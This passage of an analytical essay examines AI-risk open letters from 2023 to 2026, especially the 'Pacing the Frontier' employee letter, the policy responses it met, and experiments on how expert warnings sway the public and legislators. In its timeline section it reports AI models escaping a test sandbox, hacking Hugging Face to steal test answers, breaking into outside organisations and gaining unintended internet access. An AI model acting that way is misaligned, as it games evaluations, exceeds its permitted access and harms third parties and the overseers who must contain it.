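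Biden's executive order required developers of the largest AI models to give the government their safety test results. It lasted less than fifteen months. A president can cancel an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes but renamed them. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and has reported a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

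The most durable result is the European AI Act. France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked its rules for general-purpose models in November 2023 by objecting to binding obligations. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules have applied since August 2025. The pause letter's signers can claim a small share of the credit, although legislators had started work on the subject before the letter and the rules allow companies to keep training larger models.

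Bletchley also led to an official scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, a leading signer of the open letters, chairs the report, and so moved from letters to the kind of organised review that had helped governments regulate ozone.

Legislators still quote the one-sentence 2023 statement. A member of the House of Lords quoted it that July (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023), and Lord Fairfax of Cameron did so in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare his speech. A short statement is evidently easy to quote, but some later mentions of this one reflect lobbying rather than a lasting impression on legislators.

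### Red lines and superintelligence

On 22 September 2025, as leaders met at the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The deadline made the demand more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023. But the signers left governments to decide where the lines should be and offered only examples, such as not letting AI command nuclear weapons.

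Two days later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded by telling the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In November 2026, weeks before the deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

FLI's next statement, on 22 October 2025, asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that could outperform all of humanity at most mental tasks. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) lists signers including Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement later passed 134,000 signatures,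 which made it closer to a public petition headed by experts.

The mix of signatories was deliberate, since "public buy-in" was half of the demand. It also made the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one political camp. But a prince's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, and the companies trying to build it could point out that most signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

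In a poll FLI published alongside the statement, 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said this meant that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent includes everyone who was unsure or wanted only modest rules. Sixty-four per cent is still a clear majority, but no government has adopted the ban.

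## The 2026 letter from AI company employees

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by more than a thousand AI company employees and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, appeared on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in future, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This was a milder request than the call to ban superintelligence nine months earlier, which none of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. By early December 2026, six companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but Congress had passed no major AI law. Most of the legislators who called for action that summer cited AI models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, and few mentioned the letter.

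### A request to prepare

The signers thought AI companies might be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. Progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society might need more time to prepare, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They also argued that nobody had the tools to slow everyone together, and asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

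The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that such an agreement would need a way for companies and countries to check each other's compliance. The letter did not describe tools for doing this, name an official who should develop them, or say when anyone should use them.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, attributes its broad appeal to careful wording. The organisers wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, separated preparing from acting, and did not spell out the worst dangers or use the word "extinction". The one-sentence statement of 2023, by contrast, named extinction but proposed no remedy.

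The Decoder noted that the signers disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who also signed was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that readers might take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while signers might mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. The ambiguity probably won signatures, but it also makes the letter weaker evidence of what the signers believe.

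### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the signers, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. If officials start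 work on pacing AI development, it will be hard to tell whether Altman or the letter persuaded them.

About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff signed on the first day, according to a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The remaining employees may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the text.

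Many of the signers build the technology, so they knew more about it than most signers of earlier AI letters. But the list also includes a recruiter, a content producer and some sales staff, and outsiders cannot judge the expertise of the nearly one quarter who signed anonymously.

### Could they just stop?

In a reaction collected in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that each company faces a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they slowed together, but each gains an advantage by continuing, whatever its rivals do. A company that slowed alone would lose customers and influence. One OpenAI signer pointed out that a private agreement among the companies might also break competition law. This is a good reason to involve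 the government.

Sinofsky was partly right, because a company can stop for a short time. Altman said the July security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI survived both pauses, but stopping briefly to fix a fault does much less harm to a company than falling months behind, so they do not show that a company could withstand a long slowdown.

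The signers' argument also depends on rivals continuing at the same speed if one company slowed. If companies are racing partly because of each other's releases, a leading company that slowed alone might lead the others to slow a little too, though nobody has tested this.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies held back. The signers had asked for an international effort rather than a slowdown by American companies alone. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Compliance would be hard to check, though, because AI research inside a data centre, like an underground nuclear test, is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. That difficulty supports the signers' case for developing ways to verify an agreement before anyone needs one, though China might still refuse to sign.

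Critics also suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". Slowing the most advanced work would tend to preserve the current leaders' advantage. But it would restrict the signers' own employers first, which the DNA-screening law that Amodei, Altman and other AI executives had requested in June would not.

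The companies' private requests are better evidence of their motives. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. So a company that supports preparing for a slowdown may still want strict limits on the government's power to impose one.

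### The open-weights letter

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, technology companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Open-weight models are AI systems that anyone can download, run and modify. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use. The letter argued that open models help businesses compete and let outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

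Microsoft organised the letter, and Nvidia's chief executive wrote his first post on X about it. Willison counted 235 companies among the signers by early August, including Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, saying that it had never advocated a ban on open models but wanted a crackdown on rivals that train their models on its output on an industrial scale.

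The open-weights letter came first, companies rather than experts signed it, and its text did not oppose slowing the most advanced research, so it is not strictly a counter-statement. OpenAI could support both letters without contradicting itself. But the letters conflict in practice, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but has little control over copies that other people have downloaded. The more capable open models become, the harder it will be for any government to control the pace of AI development.

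Meta's leaders were divided. Its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Officials received several other appeals that month. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions a statement by economists who wanted stronger regulation and an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposing a standards body. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates also called for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible. An official who took up the idea of pacing after July could have got it from several sources.

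### What officials cited

The letter came in the middle of a busy year for AI policy.

| 2026 | Event | Grounds given, or main content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses what its unreleased Claude Mythos model can do | The model finds and exploits hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a global mechanism to pause AI | AI may soon build its own successors |
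| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked other companies | The models had escaped from a test |
| 23 July | Two AI safety bills in the House | Audits; power to suspend or shut down dangerous systems |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research and competition |
| 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders asks three companies to pause | Escaped models, AI-made viruses and the employees' letter |
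| 10 August | Nineteen House members ask for hearings | Escaped models and lost jobs |
| 3 September | State legislators ask companies to agree on a pace | Escaped models |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Companies are "gambling with our lives" |
| 10 September | President Trump dismisses fears of extinction | Competition with China |
| 16 September | Ten House members publish a call for legislation | Escaped models |
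| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| 31 December | Deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors | Carrying out the accord |

The July incident began when OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment without internet access. Without being told to, the models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. They were outside the sandbox for several days before the company noticed. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April.

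Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed audits and transparency reports and would have let the government suspend models that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

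Lieu later linked the employees' letter to his bill, but the bill came five days before the letter. Even the OpenAI incident may explain only the bill's timing, since legislators rarely write a bill in two days. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act drew on an earlier and broader proposal. Lieu also justified the kill switch by citing a Commerce Department export-control order from June, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He argued that officials had been forced to improvise with a trade rule.

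The clearest documented use of the employees' letter is in a letter that Sanders (2026) sent to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on 10 August. Sanders quoted its warning about losing control and told them that their own top scientists agreed with him. But he described the employees' request as "a pause button" and used it to demand an immediate pause, a demand the signers had carefully avoided making. He also began with the incidents and reminded the companies of their past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Like John McCain with the climate scientists' letter in 2003, Sanders used experts' signatures to support a view he already held.

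Other legislators argued for action without relying on the letter. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), acting on the same day as Sanders, asked the speaker of the House for hearings with AI executives and mentioned only the incidents and the threat to jobs. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The ten House members who published their appeal in September, including both sponsors of that act, called the incidents "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

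The letter may have influenced the language state legislators used. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development". They did not mention the letter, but the phrase is so close to its title that coincidence is unlikely. However, the legislators wanted the companies to negotiate a framework among themselves immediately, whereas the employees had asked the federal government to help because they thought companies could not manage it alone.

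In Kingdon's terms, the incidents opened a policy window, but the signers did not have a proposal ready. A legislator who agreed with *Pacing the Frontier* would first have had to work out what the government should build and who should pay for it. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had asked a particular official to set up a committee.

### One resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of the 1,134 people who signed the letter in July. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake.

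Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with posts about earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

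The letter had its own website, and there is no comparable view count for it. A view also means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Major news outlets covered the letter, but Lichtenberg judged the political response to Coxon faster and more bipartisan than the response to the July letter or to any of the earlier resignations. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

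Coxon was much blunter than the letter. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed in July, backed him publicly and put the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A senior employee confirming such a claim is more newsworthy than a request for "governance tools". Organisers of a mass letter would struggle to be as blunt, because every alarming phrase loses them signatures.

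Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had also given up his equity by leaving two months before it would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Most of the July signers kept their jobs, and two of their employers agreed with them.

The public was also more receptive than it had been to earlier resignations. Lichtenberg points to opposition to data centres, which became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built near them. In a survey published in June, before the letter and the resignation, 63 per cent of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly, so the letter did not create this concern. Some of the attention may also have been luck, since posts that many people have already shared tend to spread further whatever their merits.

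Trump was unmoved. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said "No, I don't have any" and that his worry was losing to China. Four days later he called fears about AI a "hoax".

### Staying or leaving

According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) went further than the July letter by urging safety-minded staff to quit.

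Others replaced the physicists who refused Star Wars money. Leading AI researchers are probably harder to replace, and if all of Anthropic's July signers had left, the company would have lost about a tenth of its staff. But the people most likely to follow Bengio's advice to leave are those who worry most about safety, and their departure could make the companies more reckless. Hubinger's support for Coxon carried weight partly because he still worked at Anthropic. The case for leaving is stronger for people who make the models more capable, as Coxon did, than for those who test the models' safety.

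### The accord and the bills

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies promised to guard against models gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person oversight board and backed the rapid building of data centres.

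The promise about unintended access looks like a response to the summer's break-ins. None of these terms creates an international effort to slow automated research. The voluntary approach also predates the letter, since an executive order of 2 June had already led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies urged Trump to publish that framework. The letter and Coxon's resignation may have made a public ceremony more attractive to a president who was calling the fears a hoax, but the incidents and the existing policy did more to shape the terms.

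The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. This was the closest match to the letter's request. The two governments were reportedly planning talks by the time the newsletter covered the letter, and Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. The planned summit therefore explains the timing better than the letter does, though the letter may have given the negotiators a topic to discuss.

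Congress produced proposals but passed no law. The House left in mid-September for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
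- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act's limit on growth comes closest to pacing, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Many of the July signers expected automated research to speed up sooner than that.

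On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards exist.

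## Experiments on how citizens and legislators respond to expert warnings

We can't observe how legislators would have behaved in the summer of 2026 without the AI employees' letter. But researchers can compare outcomes with and without a message in a randomised experiment, by showing the message to people chosen at random and withholding it from others. If the groups are large, they should be similar in every other way, so any difference between them afterwards is probably the effect of the message.

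Experiments are much less realistic than actual campaigns. Participants usually read a message once, alone, and answer questions about it within minutes. They don't see the signers on the news for a week, hear opponents reply, or argue about the message with friends. Researchers also can't randomly assign some countries to experience a missile crisis. Experiments can show whether learning what experts think changes people's beliefs, but they provide much less evidence about whether a campaign of warnings would change a law.

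### Telling people that scientists agree

Researchers have most often tested the message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested it on 10,527 people recruited online. A third read only this message, another third read it along with a statement that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and the rest read an unrelated message. Beforehand, participants underestimated the 97 per cent agreement by about 12 percentage points on average.

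The table gives the effect of the 97 per cent message as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column converts *d* into a percentage, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the percentage would be 50.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of the comparison group below the average reader of the message |
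|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned what scientists think, but the effects on their worry and their support for government action were too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Earlier research found a similar pattern. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In these, messages shifted how much people thought scientists agree by 0.56 standard deviations, but shifted beliefs and worry by only about 0.1. One of the meta-analyses found that climate messages of various kinds had no effect on support for public action, though some American experiments did find an effect.

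Adding that most climate scientists see a crisis did not make people more worried or more supportive of action. Participants had already guessed the share of scientists who hold this view to within about four percentage points, so they had little to learn. The 97 per cent message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. It corrected their estimates slightly more than other people's, probably because their initial estimates were less accurate.

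About two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so they were not representative of their countries' populations. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the message might affect people with less education differently.

An open letter is also a weaker message than the one in this experiment because it does not show what share of a profession agrees.

### Adding a rival petition

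In an experiment published in 2017, Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues tested the effect of the Oregon Petition, the largest counter-statement on climate change, with 2,167 Americans. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points among people who saw only a message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, fell by about 9 points among those who saw only the petition, and barely changed among those who saw the message and then the petition.

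Some participants read a warning before they saw the petition. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement preserved about a third of the 20-point gain. A more detailed warning that some of the signatures were fake and that very few signers had a background in climate science preserved almost two-thirds. The same year, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported a similar result from a smaller experiment. They found that material from the petition did the most damage among strong supporters of free markets, and that explaining how tobacco companies had used fake experts largely prevented this damage.

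These results suggest that organisers of a warning should expect a counter-statement and tell people in advance how to judge one. But van der Linden mainly measured people's estimates of scientific agreement, and the 27-country study shows that even a large change in those estimates has little effect on support for policy. A rival petition may therefore reduce support for policy less than the 20-point loss implies.

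A warning can also meet real disagreement among experts. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed, while others read that only 63 per cent did. Other groups read similar statements about genetically modified food. Participants' own beliefs shifted along with how much they thought scientists agreed.

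This is a problem for people who warn of extinction from AI, because they have no equivalent of the 97 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views", and that those least familiar with work on AI safety are the least concerned. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments in AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. An honest summary of expert opinion might therefore make some people less worried about AI in general.

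But it need not reassure them about extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Organisers could accurately say that half the researchers who answered put the chance at 5 per cent or more. A rival petition would be less effective against that claim than against a list of names, because the claim already allows for disagreement.

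### Warnings about AI

Critics of the 2023 extinction-risk statement feared that it would distract people from harms that AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A comparison group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content rather than tone.

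Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered those harms more likely than catastrophe.

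One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three of these would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the drop was borderline significant. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about catastrophe, a difference that could easily have been chance.

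This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes citizens care less about present harms. But because the experiment was on newspaper readers, it cannot settle many critics' larger worry, that officials may spend their limited time and money on one problem at the expense of another.

Research on the 2023 statement consists mostly of polls, in which everyone reads the same text. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, questioned 2,407 American adults three days after the statement appeared and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Yet 68 per cent worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, compared with 71 per cent in April. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reports that 23 per cent rejected the idea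 that AI would cause extinction, while others thought different threats were more pressing.

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that a risk should be a priority, and Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that such agreement may not translate into support for particular policies. The poll also could not measure how much the famous names added, which would require showing everyone the same sentence and naming the signers to only half.

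Polls on the pause letter come slightly closer to such a test. YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a pause. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question, which said that "some" leaders had signed and included an opposing view. Support was slightly lower, according to Rethink Priorities. The number of signers may not have mattered much, but the polls differed in several ways.

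Longer-term surveys also give little sign that the statement transformed public awareness. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who showed awareness of extinction risk from AI in answers to open questions. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest survey. It rose by five points between the first two surveys, both taken before the statement, and by only three over the next year, when the statement was published. The survey's organisers call their method rough, so differences this small may mean nothing.

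Campaigners have also compared extinction with other themes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four messages from a set of 18 and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The survey only ranked the messages against each other, so the extinction messages might still have moved people to act if shown alone. Respondents also had to predict their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

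Eleven months after that test, Jacob Coxon's post about extinction nonetheless reached a very large audience. Unlike a test message, a resignation is news, and people may share a frightening claim without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

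### A survey without a comparison group

A survey at Harvard shows how hard it is to measure persuasion in a self-selected audience. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderator raised objections, and the audience asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and the moderator wrote, 89 people answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

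Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

These people already agreed with the statement far more often than American voters had in 2023, so they had little room to become more favourable. Only about half of those present answered both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to stay for the second.

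There was also no comparison group, so the talk may not explain all of the change. Some people may have reconsidered because they had been asked the question an hour earlier, or may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares and the moderator acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. A simple improvement would have been to ask a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half only afterwards. That would have shown the talk's immediate effect on people who go to such events, though not on anyone else.

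Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the climate finding that a message has the most effect on people who have not heard it before, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Trust in scientists who take sides

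Experts who sign a public statement may lose some of the trust that makes their signatures useful. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, some of whom read about the endorsement. Reading about it greatly reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and, to a lesser extent, their trust in scientists generally. It also made them much less likely to request the journal's articles on covid vaccines. Biden supporters hardly changed their views of the journal, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

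*Nature* therefore lost trust among the people it most needed to persuade about vaccines, and apparently gained nothing in return. But backing a candidate is much more partisan than warning about a technology. An experiment published by John Kotcher and colleagues in 2017 was closer to the situation of most letter-writers. It showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, who either reported a finding or went further and called for action. His credibility did not suffer when he urged action in general or limits on emissions from coal power stations. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. The particular policy seems to have mattered more than the act of recommending one.

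In a survey of more than 70,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, about half thought scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and fewer than a quarter disagreed. But people may respond differently when a scientist argues for something they oppose, as Trump's supporters did.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, based partly on a survey of 129 state legislators, found that early AI lawmaking in the United States looked bipartisan and that legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. A warning that both parties can accept is less likely to endanger that bipartisanship and trust in experts than one that readers associate with a candidate.

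### Legislators and mayors

Experiments on officials are rarer, partly because there are fewer officials and they are busy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They randomly sent each office one of six versions. Some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The comparison group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics.

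Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, signed up for a webinar or attended one. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent compared with the background email, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. The difference was too small to show that stories worked better. Economic arguments did as well as ethical ones.

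These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background email, a 28 per cent rise would mean about 13 responded to the expert email. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

The emails offered information but no warning signed by famous scientists, so they tested only part of what an open letter does. Still, the success of the stories may help explain why legislators in 2026 talked so much about escaped AI models and so little about the employees' letter, since an incident, unlike a list of signers, comes with a story.

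A click, possibly by an aide, is also very different from a vote. Adam Zelizer came closer to studying lawmaking by briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each legislator to test whether the information changed the legislator's position. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* introduces his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. A legislator who changes position still needs a majority of colleagues to agree before anything becomes law.

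Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, could measure what governments did because mayors in Brazil can often act alone. They first tested whether 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, wanted research on programmes for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study. Most then moved their estimates towards its findings, but about a quarter did not change them.

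The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a national convention. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. This implies an average increase of about four points across all the invited mayors, most of whom did not attend.

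That is an impressive result for a single meeting, and it shows that evidence can change policy when it reaches an official who can act on it. But conditions were unusually favourable. The letters were cheap and simple, they brought in money, and no industry had a reason to fight them. The mayors also heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have responded to learning that reminder letters existed, or to a new interest in collecting taxes, rather than to the research itself.

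Most warnings about dangerous technology ask for something much harder, such as giving up a weapon or slowing a profitable industry. Among the historical cases, the biologists' letter of 1974 comes closest to the Brazilian experiment, because a single official could act on it. A law on AI would need majorities in both chambers of Congress and, in most cases, the president's signature. None of these experiments measured whether expert information could get such a law passed.
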